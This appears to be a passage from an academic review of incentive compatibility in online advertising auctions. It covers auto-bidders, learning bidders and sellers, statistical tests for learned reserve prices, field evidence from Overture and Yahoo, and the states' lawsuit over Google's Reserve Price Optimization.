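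Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, argue that the definition is too strict because it requires the worst outcome of a true report to be at least as good as the best outcome of any false one. A true report fails this test even against a false report that could lead to the same outcomes, if some of those outcomes are better than others. They propose comparing the reports' worst outcomes for a cautious advertiser and their best outcomes for an optimistic one. By both standards, second-price auctions give advertisers with cost targets no reason to report a stricter target. They prove this for any number of advertisers if programs can bid freely on each impression, and for two advertisers if each program uses a single multiplier.

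The proof for cautious advertisers starts from the worst equilibrium under the true target. Liaw and Zhu then construct an equilibrium for the stricter target in which the advertiser wins no additional impressions. The winners protect their impressions with enormous bids, which don't raise what they pay because the losing bids set the prices. This shows that a false target can't improve the worst case, but bidding programs may never bid that high. An advertiser who has seen where the market usually settles could still profit from misreporting. The result also doesn't cover budgets.

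### Evidence from return-constrained markets

Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, study advertisers who require a minimum return on their spending, which is equivalent to a cost target. They report that programs with such targets have the largest market share in many parts of the world. They also cite evidence that advertisers on Google's exchange, AdX, behave as if they had return constraints.

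In second-price auctions, Li and Tang show that an advertiser who demands a higher return can end up with more value after the other bidding programs have adjusted. They trace this to the feature that makes the auction truthful in a single round. The runner-up's bid sets the winner's price, but the runner-up has no reason to care how high its losing bid is. When one program changes its bids, it changes what its rivals pay on the impressions it loses. This leaves the rivals more or less room within their own targets, so they change their bids elsewhere, which may benefit the first advertiser. Even an advertiser who maximizes profit, with no budget or target, could exploit this if a rival has either.

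An advertiser would struggle to predict which misreports would benefit it. Li and Tang prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is computationally hard in general, and show that a small change in one advertiser's inputs can greatly change the others' results. Testing misreports is also unreliable, because the bidding programs in a trial affect the prices paid by those outside it. The market evidence shows that return-constrained bidders are common, but not how often they misreport.

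First-price auctions largely avoid these problems in Li and Tang's model, where each program must apply the same multiplier to all its values. Alimohammadi and colleagues also find that first-price auctions are auto-bidding incentive compatible under this restriction. Their negative result applies to programs that can choose each bid separately, which is more profitable in a first-price auction. They add that the restriction could encourage advertisers to manipulate the auction in a different way, by splitting one campaign into several with different limits. In November 2021, Google moved its AdSense auctions for content, video and games to first-price rules but left those for search and shopping unchanged. Li and Tang speculate that their results might explain this.

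### Exploiting a rival's program

An advertiser may also profit from knowing how a rival's program learns. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, study two bidders with budgets who meet in T second-price auctions. Both draw new values each round and want to win as much total value as possible without overspending. One of them, the learner, bids a multiple λ of its value and updates that multiple after every round:

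new λ = old λ + η·(budget per round − payment).

The learner bids more after spending too little and less after spending too much. Large advertising platforms use similar controllers. The other bidder, the optimizer, knows this rule and can calculate λ in advance.

Suppose both bidders draw their values uniformly from [0,1] and have a budget of 1 per round. Money left over is worth nothing to them, so they are willing to bid more than their values. If each bids a fixed multiple λ of its value, they settle on λ = 6 and each wins an average value of 1/3 per round.

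The optimizer can do better by bidding λ·(v/√3 + 1/3), where v is its value and λ is the learner's current multiple. With this rule, the optimizer bids high even on items it barely wants. It wins a third of the items that are worth nothing to it and makes the learner pay more for many of the rest. The learner's budget runs down faster, so its multiple drops to about 4.82 and items become cheaper for the optimizer. The optimizer's average value rises to 0.359, while the learner's falls to 0.293.

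Fikioris and colleagues treat this gain as the legitimate advantage of a bidder who commits to a strategy first. Their benchmark is the most the optimizer could earn if the learner always made its best response within its budget. The optimizer may divide the game into two phases in this benchmark, because a bidder with a budget can sometimes gain by spending heavily in one phase and sparingly in the other. They ask whether the optimizer could earn more than the benchmark by changing strategy so often that the learner never catches up. Against some standard algorithms, it can. In one small game without budgets, an optimizer facing a learner that uses gradient ascent earns 1/2 per round, while the benchmark for that game is 1/3.

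This tactic gains very little against the simple controller. With η near T^(−2/3), the optimizer's total value exceeds the benchmark by at most order T^(2/3), or about 0.01 per round over a million rounds, ignoring constants. The proof assigns each value of λ an upper bound on how much the optimizer could still gain when the learner is at that value. It then shows that the optimizer can earn more than the benchmark in one round only by moving the learner to a λ that is less favourable to the optimizer in later rounds.

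The general theorem requires that the learner's positive values never be tiny compared with the optimizer's. Prices and values in whole cents would satisfy this condition, but continuous uniform values do not. Fikioris and colleagues analyse the uniform example separately. For some distributions that violate the condition, the optimizer's extra gain can be almost proportional to T. The result extends to first-price auctions if the learner must use a single multiple.

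The structure of auctions makes a predictable rule safe here. A follow-up paper, *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026), covers all repeated games with budgets and finds that no deterministic learner is safe in every one. In matching pennies, for example, an opponent who can predict each move wins every round instead of half of them. The paper's more complex, randomized algorithm limits the optimizer's extra gain to order √T in every repeated game with budgets.

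### Sellers who exploit learning bidders

A seller can exploit learning programs as well. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with a lone buyer whose value in each round is 1/4 with probability 1/2, and 1/2 or 1 with probability 1/4 each. The best fixed price earns 1/4 per round. Suppose the seller gives the item away for the first half of the game and charges 1 in the second half. A mean-based program, which keeps a separate record for each value, continues to buy at a given value as long as its total profit from buying at that value is positive. It therefore buys until the final round when the value is 1/2, and until two thirds of the way through the game when the value is 1/4. The seller earns an average of 1/3 per round, and a more elaborate version of this scheme can take nearly all of the buyer's average value of 1/2 per round. Even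 if the program never bids above its value, a first-price auction with a falling reserve earns 7/24 per round, which is more than the best fixed price earns.

The program makes this mistake because it compares its results only with fixed bids. With a value of 1/2, it would have done better to act as it does at a value of 1/4 and stop buying after two thirds of the game. Braverman and colleagues design a program that also makes this comparison, and prove that no seller can earn more from it than the best fixed price would, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round.

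Two papers from 2026 find simpler protection. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a single buyer in first-price auctions whose reserve the seller can change every round. It represents the buyer's strategy as the probability of making each possible bid, with higher values never leading to lower bids. An ordinary no-regret algorithm can then choose these probabilities, but the feedback it receives is how utility would change if it shifted a little probability from one bid to another, rather than the utility that each alternative strategy would have earned.

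With this feedback, the algorithm limits what a manipulative seller can gain. In each round, the seller's revenue is at most that of some posted price plus what the program would gain, at the current rates of change, by moving all its bids to zero. Over the whole game, these possible gains add up to at most the algorithm's regret. No posted price earns more on average than Myerson's benchmark, so total revenue over T rounds exceeds T times the benchmark by at most that regret. With K possible bids, the excess is at most of order √(T·log K), or about 0.002 per round for 100 bids and a million rounds, ignoring constants. Cai and colleagues obtain nearly the same bound for a program that has to learn its own distribution of values. They also show that ordinary low regret doesn't give this protection, even if the program does better than every fixed strategy.

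Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, independently proves a similar result for several bidders with known value distributions. The result holds even if the seller changes the auction format every round, as long as raising a bid never reduces the chance of winning and bidding zero costs nothing. If all n bidders use such programs, the seller's total revenue exceeds Myerson's benchmark by at most order n·√(T·log K).

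## Measuring the incentive to manipulate in working auctions

An advertiser on a real exchange usually can't work out its best bidding strategy from published rules. It sees its own bids, the impressions it wins and what it pays for them, but several firms may each run part of the auction on private code. To find out whether truthful bidding is its best strategy, the advertiser has to vary its bids and compare the results.

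### Incentive-compatibility regret

Incentive-compatibility regret, or IC regret, is the most a bidder could gain by bidding something other than the truth. Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019), in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, define it for a bidder with value v as the maximum, over all bids b, of

E[u(v, b) − u(v, v)],

where u(v, b) is the bidder's utility from bidding b, averaged over the rivals' bids. A truthful auction has IC regret of zero.

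Suppose a bidder with value v faces one rival, whose bid is uniform on [0,1]. In a first-price auction, a truthful bid earns nothing and the best bid, v/2, earns v²/4, so IC regret is 0.25v². Now suppose the seller runs a second-price auction but sets the reserve at half the highest bid. A bid of b then earns vb − 5b²/8 on average. The best bid, 0.8v, earns 0.025v² more than a truthful bid, so IC regret is 0.025v². The gain from shading is therefore ten times as large in the first-price auction. For a bidder with value 0.8, it is 0.16 in the first-price auction and 0.016 in the second-price auction.

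To estimate IC regret from outside the auction system, Feng and colleagues have the bidder split each day's auctions at random into blocks of equal size. The bidder bids its true value in one block and a different test amount in each of the others, then records how often it wins and what it pays at each bid. A version of the UCB algorithm chooses the next day's test bids.

With 20 possible bids and 10,000 auctions a day, the error bound is about 0.013 after 30 days and 0.004 after 100, ignoring constants. A month of data is therefore enough to recognize the first-price auction in the example, but barely enough to distinguish the other auction from a truthful one. A demand-side platform can use the same kind of data to find the value at which IC regret is greatest, because a bid's winning rate and average payment determine what that bid would earn at any value.

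This design can't detect an effect that arrives only through later prices. Because the blocks are random, any of today's test bids that raise tomorrow's reserve raise it equally for every block, so the comparison between blocks doesn't change. Feng and colleagues also assume that every auction's outcome comes from the same distribution, which is untrue if the seller is learning from the test. In the histogram method, each auction taken alone has an IC regret of zero, yet one of two bidders could gain 0.026 per round by shading its bids to lower the common reserve.

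### Effects that arrive through later prices

A bidder can detect a learned reserve only by changing its bids now and looking for a difference in later auctions. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (Lahaie et al., 2018) shows that many natural versions of this experiment fail.

One mistake is to add the same amount to every bid. Suppose 35 percent of an advertiser's bids are 1 and the rest are 0.3. A reserve of 1 earns the seller 0.35 per round and a reserve of 0.3 earns 0.30, so the seller chooses 1. If the advertiser adds 0.1 to every bid, a reserve of 1.1 earns 0.385 and a reserve of 0.4 earns 0.40. The seller therefore lowers the reserve from 1 to 0.4, and the advertiser might conclude that bidding more is safe. The paper proves that adding a constant to every bid is guaranteed to move the reserve in the expected direction only when the hazard rate never falls. Multiplying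 every bid by the same factor avoids this problem because it multiplies the best reserve by that factor too.

Another mistake is to pick the auctions for the experiment at random. Suppose the seller computes one reserve for each website, and the advertiser raises a random half of its bids on every site and lowers the other half. Both halves face the same reserve the next day, so comparing them can't show whether the bids affect the reserve, however many auctions the advertiser enters. The advertiser has to raise all its bids on some websites and lower them all on others, which requires knowing or guessing how the seller groups its data. *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, an earlier abstract by Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues, adds that the effect is harder to detect when the seller also adjusts reserves for other business reasons.

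Deng and Lahaie extended this work in *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019). Because a seller rarely knows how much its bidders discount the future, they look for conditions that make truthful bidding the best plan for every possible discount factor. They prove that this holds exactly when each auction is truthful taken alone and a truthful bidder's expected utility does not depend on past bids. An advertiser can test both conditions on the same traffic.

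The test of a single round uses û(b), the profit that a bid of b would earn if b were the bidder's true value. In a truthful auction, û rises with b at a rate equal to the probability of winning, x(b). If the bidder changes its bids by a fraction α, it should therefore find that

[û(v) − û((1 − α)v)]/α ≤ v·x(v) ≤ [û((1 + α)v) − û(v)]/α.

With a uniform rival, a value of 0.8 and changes of 5 percent, the three quantities in a second-price auction are 0.624, 0.640 and 0.656. In a first-price auction, û is always zero because winners pay their bids, so the second inequality fails.

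To measure effects across rounds, the advertiser multiplies its bids for a day by a random factor, chosen separately for each group of auctions, such as those on one website. It then bids truthfully and checks whether its later profit in each group is related to the factor. Suppose a lone bidder with uniform values raises its bids by 20 percent on one site and lowers them by 20 percent on another. If the seller learns a reserve for each site, the reserves move from 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, and the bidder's truthful profits the next day are 0.08 and 0.18 per round. This negative relation suggests that the seller learns reserves from bids. A positive relation would suggest that the seller has stopped inviting low bidders to some auctions. The test can miss a seller who does both, because the effects may cancel.

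Deng's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Mechanism Design in Complex Environments* (2020), describes a trial of both tests on more than 20 million records of one large advertiser's auctions on Google's exchange. The trial used real bids and a simulated seller. The simulated seller computed the best reserve for each website and device type from the first day's bids, then applied those reserves for six days while the payment rule shifted from second-price to first-price in steps of 20 percent. The single-round test detected every mixture, except that it missed the one with 20 percent first-price payments when bids changed by only 1 percent.

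| Size of the first day's bid changes | Profit given up that day | Largest first-price share at which the test detected the learned reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.0% | 60% |
| Up to 20% | 3.5% | 80% |
| Up to 30% | 7.4% | 80% |

In a pure first-price auction, the test across rounds finds nothing at any noise level, because a truthful bidder earns zero whatever the reserve. This is a serious gap now that display advertising has largely moved to first-price rules. Advertisers in these auctions profit by shading their bids, and a learned reserve can reduce that profit, so they would need a version of the test based on shaded bids.

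Delay also makes detection harder. Deng simulated a seller whose terms on the last day depended on the advertiser's total profit over the previous days. Bid changes of 20 percent revealed the link when the seller totaled profit over two days, but changes of 40 percent were needed when it totaled profit over four.

Neither test measures how much a bidder could gain. *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) proposes an index for this, on which a score of 1 means no incentive to shade bids. Deng, Lahaie and colleagues later used an index of this kind to compare reserve policies, and Deng's thesis applies it to more than five million records from Google's exchange. When a simulated seller ran second-price auctions and set the second day's reserves from the first day's bids, the index fell from 1.0 to 0.8, though a test confined to the first day would have found no incentive to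 shade. At the margin, learning the reserves created as much incentive to shade as replacing a fifth of the auctions with first-price ones.

### Tests for the seller or an auditor

Sellers may want to know how manipulable their auction is before advertisers do. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, assume that the designer has a sample of bidders' true values. The designer lays a grid over the possible values and, for each pair of a true value and a false report on the grid, calculates the average gain from misreporting over the sample. The largest average is the estimate of the incentive to manipulate.

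Utility jumps when a bid passes the highest rival bid, so a very profitable lie might fall between two points of the grid. Balcan and colleagues prove that if the densities of bidders' values are bounded, these jumps are spread out enough for a fine grid to work. For a first-price auction with n bidders and N samples, the error is at most of order n/√N, up to logarithmic factors. With ten bidders and a million samples, that is about 0.01, ignoring constants. The bound is of order n^(3/2)/√N for the generalized second-price auctions that search engines use, in which each advertiser pays roughly the bid of the one ranked below.

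These bounds apply to a single auction with fixed rules, so they don't cover what a bidder gains by influencing later prices. A learning seller would also struggle to obtain the sample of values, because it normally has only bids, and bids equal values only if bidders are already truthful. If the seller treats shaded bids as values, it measures the incentives of hypothetical bidders with lower values than the real ones. Balcan and colleagues mention the problem of later auctions when they list reasons why truthful rules are rare in practice. Their example is a company that buys supplies by auction and uses one year's bids to set the terms for later years.

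*On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) shows how to test an auction without data on bidders' values. The tester can enter any combination of bids for all n participants and see the outcome. To check the allocation, it chooses a participant at random, fixes the other bids at random, and compares the outcomes of two bids by that participant. If the higher bid wins less, no payment rule could make the auction truthful. A second tester checks the payments as well.

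The method needs on the order of n/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of participants and ε is the share of outcomes that would have to change to make the auction truthful. No tester can use substantially fewer. With ten participants, a hundred possible bids each and an ε of 1 percent, this comes to several thousand queries, ignoring constants. Finding a single violation hidden anywhere in the auction takes exponentially many queries, on the order of a billion for 30 participants who can each bid only high or low.

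This test suits a regulator with access to the auction's code better than an advertiser, who controls only its own bids. It gives every combination of bids the same weight, so an auction could pass even though it rewards lying at a few very common bids. It also doesn't capture effects on later prices, because the proof requires the auction to be a fixed function. A learning auction changes as it receives queries. If the auditor resets it before each query, the test covers only a single round and misses the auction's incentive problems, which arise between rounds.

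### Evidence from the field

No public study appears to have documented a bidder misleading a deployed pricing algorithm and measured the gain. A convincing study would need the bidder's true values, the seller's rule for updating prices, and some way to tell how the bidder would have behaved if the seller hadn't been learning. Bidders and sellers keep the first two secret. The public evidence shows that exchanges have departed from the rules bidders expected, that bidders respond strategically to auction rules, and that better-chosen reserve prices raise revenue.

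*Questioning Second-Price Auctions in Ad Tech* (Wilson, 2018) reports that three of the four exchanges checked did not behave like second-price auctions. Wilson worked on data science at AdRoll, a firm that buys ad space for advertisers and needs to know the auction type to decide what to bid. The finding is evidence about sellers' rules, and it shows that at least one large buyer was testing them.

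The best-documented case of strategic bidding comes from Overture, a search-ad company that later became part of Yahoo. In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) studied every bid in 1,000 of its top keyword markets from June 15, 2002 to June 14, 2003. Overture generally ran first-price auctions and let advertisers change their bids at any time. Suppose a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another. They outbid each other a cent at a time until the second bids $0.61. The first then drops to the minimum of $0.05, the second drops to $0.06, and they start outbidding each other again. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this sawtooth pattern in most keywords most of the time. Bidding software made the cycles faster.

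They estimate that a truthful auction, the VCG mechanism, would have raised revenue by about 7 percent on keywords with at least ten bidders. Across all keywords, it would have earned about a third less than Overture did. Both figures are lower bounds on VCG revenue, because they use each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value, and the true value may have been higher.

Advertisers in the Overture data bid strategically, but they were not manipulating a learner. They were reacting to one another's current bids, and Overture set prices from those bids rather than from what earlier auctions had revealed. An advertiser who dropped its bid to $0.05 wanted a cheaper click immediately. The cycles do show that advertisers would change their bids every few minutes for small savings, and manipulating a reserve would take the same kind of effort.

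Edelman and Ostrovsky looked again in 2005, when Google and Yahoo had moved to rules based on second prices. They recorded the rankings for ten keywords about every seven minutes from March 23 to April 4. The median time an advertiser stayed on top was 14 minutes on both search engines, though one advertiser stayed on top for "car rent" on Yahoo throughout. They had no bid data for this period, so they could not rule out technical causes for the changes in ranking.

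The main experiment with reserves estimated from bids took place at Yahoo. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2010), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, used auction theory to set new reserves for a randomly selected treatment group and kept the old reserve of 10 cents for the control group. Revenue increased substantially. When they estimated the distribution of values, they dropped the highest bid in each auction, which limits manipulation by the top bidder. If the bids are 10, 4 and 3, the top bidder can lower their bid to 5 without changing the estimate, and can influence it only by bidding below 4 and giving up first place. The other bidders can still affect the estimate by shading their bids, and the revenue result doesn't show whether anyone tried to.

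*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, a later field experiment at a large publisher, found that reserve prices raised revenue by 35 percent compared with having none. It also found evidence that advertisers need a minimum number of impressions. In *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, a draft of the same study, advertisers raised their bids when reserves went up. Most theory on manipulation assumes that bidders would rather lose an item than overpay for it, but these advertisers don't behave that way. They may have less reason to hold back bids, but a seller who mistook their higher bids for higher values might raise the reserve again, even without any manipulation.

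Few experiments run long enough to measure the incentive to manipulate directly. Paes Leme and colleagues distinguish short-term tests, which measure the immediate benefit of a reserve price, from long-term tests, which would capture how bidders and sellers respond to each other. Their tests are short-term. The evidence on automated bidding also does not establish how often advertisers misreport.

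### Google's Reserve Price Optimization

The most prominent dispute about learned reserves comes from a lawsuit that Texas and other US states brought against Google in 2020. Among many other claims, the states allege that Google's Reserve Price Optimization (RPO) program used advertisers' past bids to raise their price floors on AdX, Google's exchange, and that Google did not tell them. In a February filing, the Plaintiff States (2024) argue that this violated state laws against deceptive trade practices.

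Google (2024) asked the court to dismiss these claims, arguing that the states' allegations about RPO do not amount to a violation of those laws. A motion to dismiss challenges the legal basis of the claims and leaves factual disputes for later. In a November 2021 statement, Google had called the lawsuit as a whole "riddled with inaccuracies" (Carrier Management, 2021).

In January 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas refused to dismiss the case (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). The court did not decide whether the allegations about RPO are true, and the case may have moved on since. OpenX (2025), a rival exchange, made related allegations in an August 2025 complaint. It says that Google used a program called Project Poirot against header bidding, which lets websites offer ad space to several exchanges at once. OpenX alleges that the program did not target AdX,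 even though AdX used RPO.

If the states' description is accurate, RPO gave advertisers a reason to shade their bids or bid as if their values came from a different distribution, and it raised prices for those who kept bidding truthfully. The lawsuit concerns harm to advertisers who didn't know about the floors, so it provides no evidence that any of them manipulated the program.

### Secrecy as a defence

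A bidder who doesn't know that the seller is learning from bids has no reason to mislead the seller, so a seller may want to keep its rule secret. Secrecy can work for a while, because bidders take time to adjust. Even though bidders had been told that exchanges were switching from second-price to first-price auctions, prices rose at first, then fell as bidders learned to shade their bids.

The protection is weakest against large bidders. In Deng's trial, the advertiser gave up 3.5 percent of one day's profit to detect learned reserves. In the histogram example, shading raised a bidder's profit by 31 percent, a gain that would recover the profit lost to the test in less than three hours once the reserve had fallen. A bidder can also skip the test and find a profitable bidding rule by trial and error, as the simulated bidders did against neural-network auctions.

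Small advertisers may never learn whether their bids affect their prices. The error in the test across rounds shrinks with the square root of the number of groups, so an advertiser active on a hundredth as many websites gets an estimate with ten times the error. Secrecy therefore works best against small advertisers, but they could rarely distort the seller's estimates much, and many of them bid through a demand-side platform that has enough data to run the test for all of them.

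It also has a drawback, because bidders will report their values without studying the rules only if they believe the auction is truthful. If they suspect a hidden reserve, they may guess at how much to shade their bids, even if the seller has removed the incentive to shade. Deng warns that bidders who struggle to find the best strategy can make revenue unstable. In an interview with the trade publication AdExchanger, the economist Li rejected the idea that a seller could trick bidders into paying more by telling them very little, saying that "mature markets don't work like that".

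A seller can make detection harder by grouping its data in ways that bidders can't guess, or by waiting longer before it uses their bids. Delay helps even after bidders learn how their bids are used, because it also deters impatient bidders. Hidden grouping only makes experiments more expensive, and a patient bidder has to work out the groups just once.

A seller can keep random choices secret for longer than rules, because bidders cannot use past experiments to predict the next random draw. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's occasional zero reserves and Huh and Kandasamy's secret sample of bids therefore both work even if the seller publishes the rest of the algorithm.
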